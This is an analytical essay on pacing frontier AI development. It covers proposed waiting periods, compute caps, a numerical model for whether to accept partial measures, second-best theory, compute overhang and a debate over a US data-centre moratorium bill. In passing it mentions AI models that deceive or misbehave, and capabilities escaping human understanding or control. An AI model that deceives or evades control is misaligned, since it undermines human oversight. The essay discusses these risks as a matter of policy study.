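Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. It is a problem for every measure described so far because each takes time. A two-month audit is not much use if the company trains a much stronger model in one month.

In July 2026, employees petitioned Washington with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them had signed at one count. It warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked for an international effort to develop those tools.

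The statement contains no limit, threshold or date, so it can't be placed at a specific point on the scale. People who disagree about what should come next signed it. The Decoder notes that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Amodei also signed. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work.

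Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period for uses of AI that fall between two extremes. He accepts that AI already helps with ordinary tasks such as writing code to filter data, and he thinks no company should let a model build its successor without human intervention or understanding. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could make the wait much longer. According to Hot Air's summary, there would probably be narrow exceptions for work on alignment, safety and security.

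Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers could not use the model to design the next one until 30 April. In the meantime, they could keep using its predecessor, which might be only slightly weaker. Most of the research would continue, so a wait of this length would delay progress less than one might expect.

Lifland projects that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how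 AI progress might accelerate, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that his results are highly uncertain.

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. The rest of that time would have to come from longer waits or from the agency's power to block.

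Anthropic's voluntary version is weaker still. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver should stop. Lifland is more positive, and sees value in practising the technique before a law requires it.

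The company also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety. The company says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Lifland's model implies that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The security repairs may well be worth more than the delay.

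### Control of compute

Governments can also limit access to chips. The United States already restricts which foreign buyers can get advanced AI chips, and Amodei wants to keep those controls while talking to China about safety. Export controls don't limit how American companies use chips at home.

A domestic limit could take several forms. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research and development, but let them use other chips to serve customers. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate protection. If the tests work, his approach is more precise, because it would not restrict a safe model, however much computing power its developer used. But Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can yet reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear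 that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". A computing cap is less precise, but an inspector can enforce it without knowing what a model might do.

At this end of the scale, a partial measure can become a halt using the same mechanism. MIRI's treaty also works by limiting compute, and a government that could hold research to half its present level could presumably hold it to a tenth. A halt differs from a partial measure in how low the limit is and whether other countries share it.

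### The case for correcting course along the way

Amodei rejects a full stop for three reasons. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong, so he dislikes comparing AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If he is right, governments can reduce the danger by improving those choices, without halting development.

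The best argument for incremental rules is that the first version of any rule will probably be wrong. Hot Air's article includes the complaint that model legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's older threshold, although the largest models now take about 10²⁷. If those figures are right, a threshold that once identified frontier models is now 1% of the compute used to train the largest ones. An agency that can revise the number each year will make smaller mistakes than a legislature that fixes it for a decade, and it can tighten the rule as easily as loosen it.

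Continued AI development also produces evidence. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he thinks there is almost no end to what researchers can learn from them. Leicht adds that the chip supply currently limits progress, which gives regulators some time to respond to each new problem. That argument is weaker if AI research accelerates a great deal on the chips companies already have.

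Partial governance would also allow AI's benefits to continue. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure was found a few years later. His forecast may be far too optimistic, but people die when a treatment arrives ten years late, and anyone arguing for a halt has to count those deaths.

Slow, domestic rules would also largely preserve the democracies' lead, which Leicht does not want to put at risk. How much they could slow down without losing that lead is uncertain. Hot Air puts a Chinese model released in November 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best on one index, which would leave almost no room to slow down, while the blogger thezvi thinks the real American lead is larger than even Amodei does. If the lead is about six months, as MIRI estimates, the democracies could absorb the delay from a 60-day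 wait, but that delay would use up more than half the lead.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, defend a cautious form of this approach. They are unsure how soon AI will automate its own development, or how much that would speed up progress, since shortages of computing power or data might hold it back. They therefore want governments to take steps now that would make it possible to slow down later if necessary, and that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated. Someone who thinks disaster is much less likely than MIRI does could accept these steps.

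Amodei's weakest point is his claim that AI can be built safely, which thezvi finds unexplained in the essay. Thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If so, the dispute with MIRI is mainly about China and verification. If not, Amodei must believe that the benefits justify continuing even without a race, and he would need a much stronger argument that the work is safe.

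### When an audit finds a dangerous system

Supporters of a halt ask who would stop a company if an evaluator concluded that a model it was still testing was too dangerous to use and the company disagreed.

The state laws might require the company to report an incident that has already happened. The White House Accord sends the evaluator's findings to a committee of the company's own board. An embedded evaluator can warn the public if the agreement with the company allows it. In all three cases the company makes the final decision, at the moment when it would lose the most by stopping. Anthropic's promise to stop if it lost confidence in safety has the same limitation, because Anthropic would judge whether that had happened.

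The best available answer is to pass a law, before it is needed, that lets an agency block AI models, including their training and internal use. Amodei's proposal would do this. It would also let the government test how well companies protect their models from theft, which matters because a blocked model could still be stolen from the company's computers. Under such a law, the evaluator would report to an official who could order the model blocked.

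That answer works well for a single reckless company, but less well if the evaluator has found a problem with the way everyone builds these systems, because other companies might be weeks from the same result. The agency could respond by raising its requirements for every model above the threshold. If no company could meet them, none could lawfully go further, and partial governance would have produced a national pause that its supporters could defend as a response to evidence.

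A government could still block only companies within its own borders. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, a government that had blocked its own companies would soon have to choose between letting them resume and getting other countries to stop as well.

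## When a flawed intermediate outcome is worth accepting

Suppose Congress is about to vote on a law that requires audits of frontier AI but lets development continue. A campaigner who wants a halt has to decide whether to support it. The law might directly make the future safer or more dangerous, and it might make a later halt more or less likely. People often argue about both effects at once, which makes it hard to tell where they disagree.

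A small decision model can separate them. The model is this text's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- vN is the chance of a good future if the world stays as it is.
- vP is the chance of a good future if the world adopts the partial measure and goes no further.
- vH is the chance of a good future if the world reaches a halt.
- hP is the chance that a halt follows if people accept the partial measure.
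- hN is the chance that a halt follows if they refuse it.

A "good future" here is one in which people survive, stay in control and eventually get most of the benefits of advanced AI.

If people accept the measure, either a halt follows or the world stops there, so the overall chance of a good future is hP × vH + (1 − hP) × vP. If they refuse, it is hN × vH + (1 − hN) × vN. Subtracting the second expression from the first and rearranging gives the condition for accepting:

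(hP − hN)(vH − vN) + (1 − hP)(vP − vN) > 0

The first term is the change in the chance of a halt, multiplied by how much better a halt is than the present course. The second term is the effect of stopping at the partial measure, multiplied by the chance that no halt follows.

The "worst of both worlds" argument is about the second term: it is that vP is lower than vN. Even if that's true, a bad measure may be worth accepting if it often leads to a halt. Accepting a measure can also be a mistake even when the measure helps.

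### Three worked cases

In all three cases, a halt gives a 0.8 chance of a good future, and refusing the measure leaves a 0.05 chance of a halt.

| Case | vN | vP | Accept if hP is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist offered a harmful measure | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Pessimist offered a harmful measure | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Pessimist offered a helpful measure | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The optimist thinks the present course has an even chance of going well. Refusing gives 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.515. Accepting gives 0.4 + 0.4 × hP, which is higher only if the measure raises the chance of a halt (hP) from 5% to above about 29%, and few laws could plausibly do that.

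In the pessimist's case, the harmful measure also cuts the chance of a good future by a fifth. But the pessimist should accept it if it raises the chance of a halt from 5% to about 8%, because a pessimist has less to lose from a bad measure and more to gain from a halt. Two people can therefore agree entirely about what a law would do and still be right, given their own views, to vote differently.

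In the last case, the measure raises the chance of a good future from 0.10 to 0.12 if nothing follows it. But suppose legislators would then consider the problem solved, and the chance of a halt would fall from 5% to 1%. The lower chance of a halt would reduce the chance of a good future by 0.04 × 0.7, or 0.028, while the measure itself would add only about 0.020, so the pessimist should refuse it.

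*how valuable are weak ai safety regulations*, an essay by a supporter of a global ban, found the evidence inconclusive on whether weak rules lead to strong ones. If weak rules make strong ones neither more nor less likely, hP equals hN, the path term disappears, and people should accept any measure that helps in itself. The essay supports weak rules but predicts that their direct effect on the risk of extinction will be small.

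A hasty measure could also make later laws worse, even if it doesn't make them less likely. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare quick legal fixes to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make each later change harder. Their example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. They want Congress to set up an expert agency rather than wait for a perfect law. The agency would itself be a partial measure, but later laws could build on it.

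Numbers like these can look more scientific than they are. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns against catastrophe estimates whose precision hides the assumptions behind them. Nobody knows whether vN is 0.1 or 0.5. The thresholds are more useful than the inputs because we can ask someone who rejects a law how likely the law would have to make a halt before they changed their mind.

### Asking for a halt is a separate decision

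The model so far concerns an offer that is already on the table. A campaign is different because nobody can be sure what it will produce. Suppose that asking for a halt yields one with chance a, yields a flawed pause with chance b, and otherwise changes nothing. Let vF be the chance of a good future under the flawed pause. Leaving aside any halt that would have happened anyway, the campaign beats doing nothing if:

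a(vH − vN) > b(vN − vF)

Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of producing a halt and a 30% chance of producing a flawed pause. For an optimist with vN at 0.5 and vF at 0.4, the expected gain from a halt is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, and the expected loss from a flawed pause is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, so the campaign is not worth running. For a pessimist with vN at 0.1 and vF at 0.08, the gain is 0.035 and the loss is 0.006, so it is worth running. The gain outweighs the loss for the optimist only if a halt is more than a third as likely as a flawed pause, while for the pessimist it only has to be more than 1/35 as likely.

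This makes it hard to talk a pessimist out of campaigning, because someone who gives the present course a 10% chance of ending well can lose at most those ten points. Even if every flawed pause led to certain disaster, the campaign in the example would still come out slightly ahead, with a gain of 0.035 against a loss of 0.03. Leicht addresses his argument to people who care mainly about catastrophe, so he has to show both that flawed pauses are bad and that Congress is more than seven times as likely to produce one as a halt, on these numbers.

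The formula leaves out the possibility that a flawed pause is later repaired. If one in four flawed pauses led to a proper halt, the optimist's average result after a flawed pause would be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as with no pause. Opponents of pausing therefore need to explain why a flawed pause would usually not be repaired.

Being better than nothing is also a low standard for a weak regulation, because campaigners could spend their time on something else. The essay *how valuable are weak ai safety regulations* gives this as its main reason for preferring to work on strong rules. It distinguishes campaigning for a bill from endorsing it, which takes very little effort. An organisation can endorse California's SB 53 and still support a stronger bill, because the two don't compete.

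Suppose the same effort spent on audits had a 40% chance of success, and audits would raise the optimist's 0.5 to 0.55 and the pessimist's 0.1 to 0.12. The optimist should work on audits, for an expected gain of 0.02. The pessimist would gain only 0.008 from working on audits, compared with 0.029 from campaigning for a halt. Both should still welcome audits that someone else wins, unless they expect the audits to make a halt much less likely.

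### The theory of the second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a well-known result about falling short of an ideal, under the title "The General Theory of Second Best". Their colleague Harry Johnson encouraged them, according to *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025). The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* finds the idea earlier, in Vilfredo Pareto's work on free trade at the start of the twentieth century.

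An ideally efficient economy has to meet several conditions at once. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of them cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when an economy has two or more faults, removing one might not improve it, and adding another might.

A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Monopolies usually charge too much and sell too little. But if nobody can tax the pollution, the low output also keeps the air cleaner. Breaking up the monopoly would lower prices, but the added pollution could still leave people worse off.

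A halt also depends on several parts working together. If one is missing, the others might do harm, for instance by stopping the more careful developers while the rest continue. The theory rules out assuming that a partial measure is better than the alternatives just because it is closer to a halt.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a numerical version: if only settings below 6 on some scale are available, the best of them may be 2, not the one nearest to 6. But he adds that the closest available option plausibly is the best one if closeness is measured by things that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better. The number of AI chips a pause covers isn't valuable in itself; people want a halt for the sake of safety. So although a pause covering 60% of the world's AI chips looks closer to a halt than no pause does, it might provide less safety than no pause.

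The theory shows that nobody can assume a partial measure helps, not that such a measure is harmful. Whether it helps depends on the whole structure of the situation. *Theory of Second Best* points out that an economy with unavoidable faults may give policy more scope to do good. Leicht's heading "Second Best Is Worst" is a much stronger claim than Lipsey and Lancaster's, and he has to support it with facts about AI and Congress.

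The theory of the second best also assumes that the obstacle is fixed, so it can help show whether vP is lower than vN, but not whether accepting a measure changes hP. For example, if China refuses to join a pause this year, the pause might do harm this year, but it might also persuade China to negotiate.

### The beliefs behind the numbers

People's numbers depend mostly on how hard they think alignment is, how soon they expect dangerous AI, and how likely they think rival countries are to cooperate.

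Some researchers in AI governance have compared three broad strategies under different answers about alignment and timing:

- **Cooperative development:** several developers continue under regulation and use AI they can trust to build defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous systems spread.
- **Strategic advantage:** one country or a small alliance tries to build aligned AI first, usually through a national project.
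- **Global moratorium:** countries jointly stop or greatly slow the most advanced development.

The researchers scored the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. At 1 to 3, today's training methods are enough. At 4 to 7, experimental methods would work, such as tools for looking inside a model. At 8 to 10, alignment needs a fundamentally new approach or is impossible. "Short" timelines meant less than five years until AI transforms the world, and "long" ones meant more than twenty.

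They favoured cooperative development at any level of alignment difficulty if there is enough time, but ruled it out on very short timelines because the pressure to race would be too strong. They preferred strategic advantage when timelines are fairly short and alignment is easy or moderately hard. If alignment is very hard and timelines are not long, they saw a moratorium as the only workable option, since it makes no difference who wins a race to build AI that nobody can control.

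These rankings assume that each strategy is achievable, so they compare the model's values for the outcomes but leave out the probabilities of reaching them. The researchers judged a moratorium the safest strategy but the hardest to get governments to adopt. They also thought a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, which would put vF well below vN.

They had worked out each ranking as if the difficulty of alignment were known. When a reader objected, one of the researchers agreed that allowing for uncertainty would probably make a moratorium do better. The model gives a similar result. Someone who weights the optimist's and pessimist's numbers equally has vN at 0.3 and vP at 0.24, and should accept the harmful measure if hP is above about 0.15, which is closer to the pessimist's threshold than to the optimist's.

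Time affects both the values and the chances. A modest law that would lead to a halt after ten years does not help if dangerous AI arrives in two, so hP must be the chance of a halt that comes soon enough. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees growing evidence that AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If he is right, campaigners may get one or two opportunities to act rather than a long series of small steps.

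After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so even a united party would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects that winning them at today's level of concern would be very hard, or would mean weakening a bill until it was not especially useful. He guesses that strong legislation will need another public shock at least as great as the attack on Hugging Face.

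If Wiblin is right, much of the chance of a halt depends on a shock that campaigners don't control, and a partial measure matters mainly because it affects how the country responds. Suppose such a shock has a 50% chance of happening in time and, without preparation, a 10% chance of leading to a halt if it does. Then hN is 0.05. If earlier laws and trained officials raised that 10% to 20%, hP would be 0.10. That increase is large enough for the pessimist to accept a slightly harmful measure, but far too small for the optimist.

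Better prospects for cooperation can, unexpectedly, strengthen the case for refusing a partial measure. If rivals will never agree, hP and hN are both close to zero, and people should judge the measure by its direct effects. Refusing is safer for people who think rivals are quite likely to agree to a halt anyway. Raising hN from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the pessimist's threshold for the harmful measure from 8% to 22%, and the optimist's from 29% to 40%.

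### Whether too little regulation costs more than too much

Some supporters of stopping AI think this kind of calculation gives too much weight to the risk of bad rules. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She expects badly designed rules to err mostly by slowing development unintentionally, which she counts as the same kind of small harm.

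She also doubts that a society that stopped AI would go an extremely long time without restarting it. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If the technology is as good as people hope, they won't forget about it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried about excessive caution, partly because advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers. *bostrom goes unheard* discusses his view and includes a reply much like Grace's, that a society could have a thousand years to correct too much caution but would get no second chance after building misaligned AI.

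The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, gives reasons to think the mistake would be hard to correct. He sees little sign that researchers are close to a dramatic improvement in controlling AI, so rules that last until regulators stop worrying could last a very long time. The rules would also have to expand as AI gets cheaper. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, work that cost $1 million four years ago now costs $100. A regulator who wanted to keep controlling that work would have to watch far more people and machines. He thinks the rules could eventually cover most computing and would in effect need a world government.

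One reader replied to Hanson that safety doesn't depend only on new discoveries, because AI companies in a hurry make careless mistakes and could apply what they already know if they had more time. The reader attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to such mistakes. If that estimate is even roughly right, a pause could help a good deal without a breakthrough.

In this model, the value of a halt depends heavily on whether it would end. Suppose a halt gives a 0.9 chance of a good future if it eventually ends, and none if it never does. The second assumption is harsh, because people might live well for a long time without superintelligence. With an 11% risk that the halt is permanent, the overall chance of a good future is about 0.8, the figure used in the earlier cases. The pessimist would prefer a halt to the present course unless the risk of permanence exceeded 89%. The optimist's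 limit is 44%, and Hanson's argument might well persuade someone that the risk is that high. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so much of his dispute with Grace is about how dangerous AI is.

Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* describes an interview with Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who favours some regulation. Etzioni said he was terrified of what democracies do when fear leads them to regulate something they don't understand, and he expects politicians to exploit the issue to win elections. Grace is much less worried about involving the public. Etzioni's fear casts doubt on her expectation that bad rules would mostly just slow things down, though it doesn't show that they would be as harmful as unregulated AI.

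That expectation is the part of Grace's argument that matters most for flawed pauses. Her comparison works if regulation can be either too strict or too lax, but not both. A national pause could be too strict at home and too lax abroad. Someone could therefore agree with Grace about the size of the two errors and still reject that pause.

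## The argument that a flawed pause is worse than none

Leicht expects that if campaigners for a halt succeed, Congress will produce something like a pause that is too strict at home and too lax abroad. He argues that such a pause would leave people who fear catastrophe in more danger than no pause.

### The data-centre moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, prompted the essay. The bill would stop anyone in the United States from building or upgrading an AI data centre. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

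The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition is that federal officials approve AI products before release and make sure they do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The others cover job losses, sharing AI companies' wealth with the public, electricity bills, the climate, local consent to new sites, subsidies and union labour.

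The bill would let existing data centres keep running and has no limit on training. Its approval system would apply only to products that a company wants to release, so a company could keep training models in those data centres and using them internally. The bill doesn't call for a treaty either, though it would ban most exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Leicht still expects a construction ban to crash the AI market and stop the progress that depends on new data centres.

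WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Roll Call's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* (2026) reported that the Trump administration planned to back the industry. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

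### Leicht's argument in five steps

Leicht doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Present conditions are unusually good for safety. The supply of chips limits the pace of progress, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain.
2. A pause works only with an enforceable international treaty, because a single country outside it could become the new home of frontier AI.
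3. The coalition that could pass a pause in the United States would take a quick domestic version and leave the treaty for later.
4. The domestic version would move chips, money and talent to other countries, beyond the reach of American voters and perhaps of any democracy.
5. Campaigning for a halt therefore tends to produce something worse than nothing.

He argues for the third step at most length. People worried about catastrophe are too few to pass a pause alone, so they would need allies who care more about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies. All of these causes have bigger lobbies. He thinks the law might lose its export ban or its limits on what companies do internally during the final bargaining. Politicians would also want a victory before the next presidential primaries, and a treaty takes much longer than a domestic bill. He expects them to pass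 the domestic part with a vague promise to deal with other countries later.

Leicht also thinks the coalition will probably pass nothing, because past alliances between the populist left and right have achieved little in Congress. He can consistently think that a pause is unlikely and that it would be harmful, but the less likely a bad pause is, the less campaigners risk by asking for a good one. If a bad pause is very unlikely, his case rests mainly on the damage he expects a failed campaign to do to AI politics and on his doubt that a radical demand would help moderates.

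### Warnings from 2023

Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re Not Ready*, had described much the same danger three years earlier. Holden Karnofsky was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and that through her he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause covering stronger models, the chips used to train them, and the algorithms. But he worried that campaigning for it might lead to a "partial pause", which could take several forms:

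- Some countries pause, and many researchers move to others.
- Governments ban large training runs but let work continue on chips, algorithms and improvements to finished models. When the ban ends, or someone finds a way round it, progress is much faster than it would otherwise have been.
- The rules have so many loopholes that they work on trust. Cautious people leave the field and careless ones race ahead.
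- Governments restrict the wrong thing, such as releasing models instead of training them.

Karnofsky thought a partial pause could be better than none. He thought an American moratorium on training runs larger than the biggest of the day would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support and intended it to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risk. He would have accepted it even with weak enforcement at home, no progress on international enforcement, and no limits on chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause would be bad if it came by executive order, enforcement was patchy, and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

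That puts him at odds with Leicht's second step, since he thought a national pause might help bring about international action rather than having to wait for it. The data-centre bill meets only some of his conditions. It would be an act of Congress, but it restricts buildings rather than training, and most of the conditions for lifting it have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Belrose was more pessimistic in that year's debate. She distinguished the pause that campaigners would choose from the one that governments would probably adopt, and predicted that the real one would leave out both other countries and chip development. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to leave, and some could stay at home and use chips abroad over the internet. As other countries caught up, the pressure to lift the pause would grow. (Her fear of global tyranny is a separate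 objection, and concerns a pause that works.)

She also expected safety research to suffer, because researchers would be stuck with models no stronger than GPT-4. That argument is much weaker now. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and the models of 2026 give them far more to study. Her argument about chips piling up during a pause holds up better.

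### How overhang gives back some of the delay

An overhang forms in four steps:

1. Developers build stronger models by using more chips, better chips and better methods.
2. A pause stops them from training stronger models. Unless it also covers factories and research, the chips and methods keep improving.
3. The strongest model stays where it was, while the strongest model that someone could build gets better every month.
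4. When the pause ends, developers can put everything they have saved into a single training run, and capability jumps.

A numerical example with invented rates shows how much of the delay remains after a pause ends. "Effective compute" here means the operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that the strongest model's effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and that a pause stops all frontier training for three years. Chips and methods keep improving during the pause, but the available effective compute grows only fourfold a year because companies that can't sell stronger models invest less. Normal growth resumes at the end of year 3, and within a year developers are using all the improvements accumulated during the pause.

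| Year | Strongest model without a pause | What developers could build during the pause | Strongest model with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 (pause ends) | 1,000 | 64 | 1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 640 | 640 |

A 64-fold increase normally takes about 1.8 years, so the developers make up 1.8 years of the three-year delay, leaving a net delay of 1.2 years. But in year 4 the strongest model goes from 1 to 640, an increase that normally takes 2.8 years.

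The same pause can delay dangerous AI and also make its arrival more abrupt. The pause helps if researchers can use the three quiet years to make future systems safer. It may do harm if safety depends on studying each generation of models before the next one appears, because year 4 leaves little time for that.

How much of the delay remains depends on what the pause covers. None remains if chips and methods still improve tenfold a year, while all three years remain if neither improves, which is why MIRI wants to control chips and research as well as training. Belrose calculated the effect of chips alone. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, so at that rate it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause. That equals only 1.2 years of progress at the growth rate in the example, so cheaper chips alone would leave nearly nine of the ten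 years of delay. A pause loses most of its delay only if companies also stockpile chips or keep improving their methods.

The length of the delay also depends on how a pause ends. If regulators raised the limit tenfold each year after year 3, there would be no jump, and the world would keep the full three-year delay for as long as the limit held. But with so much unused capacity, companies would push for faster increases, and Belrose expected the end to be rapid or haphazard. Governments that raced to catch up afterwards might erase what was left of the delay. If investors and engineers had moved on, rebuilding the industry would lengthen it.

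The data-centre moratorium would probably leave fewer spare chips than the pauses Belrose had in mind. Manufacturers would have less reason to make chips with no new American data centres to fill and most exports banned. Methods could still improve quickly, particularly if AI systems in existing data centres did the research. A supporter of pausing who replied to Leicht section by section thinks taking people out of AI research will speed up progress far more than spare chips could. If so, the bill's lack of rules on internal use is a worse flaw than the overhang it might create.

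### Buying time, or changing who leads

Leicht compares a pause to reshuffling a deck when he already likes his hand. Investors might not return after losing money in a crash, and governments that paid little attention to AI the first time would be involved from the start of a second attempt.

The critic replied that a pause is meant to give people time to improve the current situation, and doesn't require swapping it for an unknown one. The critic was also not very happy with the current situation, because competition between companies drives a race, and who leads matters little if the race ends in extinction.

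Leicht called the first point fair and clarified his argument in reply. He doubts that today's AI companies, which depend on constant expansion, could survive a pause in their present form. But people now know that advanced AI is feasible, and many would still want the money or the strategic advantage. They would look for other routes, including ones designed to avoid regulators' attention. The next attempt might begin in a government laboratory outside the United States and need fewer specialised chips.

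His first premise partly undercuts his argument. If advanced AI needs an enormous infrastructure that only a few countries can build, nobody can quickly recreate it elsewhere, so a pause delays progress by at least the time rebuilding takes. A pause could easily lead to a few years of delay and then a worse set of leaders. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which roughly limits how long the United States would stay ahead. The estimate doesn't cover how fast Chinese companies would advance after that, with fewer chips and no newer American models to learn from.

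Even people who don't care who builds superintelligence have a strong reason to care where it is built, because a government can only stop development within its reach. If a failed pause scattered the industry across countries that would never join a treaty, or pushed it towards methods that don't need large data centres, a real halt would be harder afterwards. This version of Leicht's argument should worry MIRI most, and the critic's point about the race doesn't address it.

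### What the export ban would stop

Leicht predicted that a coalition might drop the export ban, and a reader of the exchange pointed out that the data-centre bill already had one. Leicht mentions the ban in his essay, but objects that supply chains would move over time and that people could gather existing chips in other countries.

The bill's text is stricter than either side's description of it. Ocasio-Cortez's office describes a ban on exports to countries that lack equivalent safety and environmental laws. Under the U.S. Senate text, a country would need laws comparable to all those required to end the American moratorium, including the protections for workers. Probably no country has them all, so at first the ban would cover nearly everyone, including allies. It would also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country. This partly answers Leicht's point about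 chips already abroad, though the ban would be harder to enforce on hardware that left the United States years ago.

There are still several ways around the ban. It covers hardware for AI data centres and for training or running AI at scale, but apparently not the machines that make chips, and other countries could build up their own production. The bill doesn't stop researchers from emigrating or investors from moving their money elsewhere. A foreign government could also qualify to buy American chips by passing comparable laws to regulate AI, without pausing it. It could then keep building data centres while construction in the United States waited for Congress.

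A lasting ban would also need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. The United States would be asking both governments to enforce controls that cut off their own data centres.

The ban would slow the move abroad by more than Leicht allows for, quite possibly by years, because building a new producer of advanced chips takes a long time. His fourth step is therefore doubtful for a short pause but still plausible for a long one. Under this bill, the pause could last as long as Congress failed to agree on jobs, wealth and electricity costs.

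The concentration of chip production also bears on the second step. Leicht thinks one country's refusal to join is enough to derail a treaty, and that the United States lacks the influence over its allies and the leverage over China to bring everyone in quickly. He may well be right about China, which has a large AI industry of its own. But a small country that stayed out would need hundreds of thousands of chips to become a centre of frontier AI. The supply chain that Leicht wants to protect is therefore also the best tool for making a treaty work, because the democracies that control it could refuse to sell those chips.

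### What Congress would pass

The data-centre bill gives some support to Leicht's third step, since only one of the bill's conditions deals with catastrophe. Proposals in the states also support it, because a state has even less power than Congress to bind other countries. Lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed pauses on data centres, according to *Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill* (Keegan, 2026).

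Later bills give a more mixed picture. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) kept the export ban, although a bill with so few sponsors hasn't been through any serious bargaining. The Sanders–Casar bill on superintelligence would cover development inside companies, one of the parts that Leicht expected a coalition to drop. Safety campaigners can apparently influence a draft, then. But the bill would take effect without other countries taking part, much as Leicht predicted.

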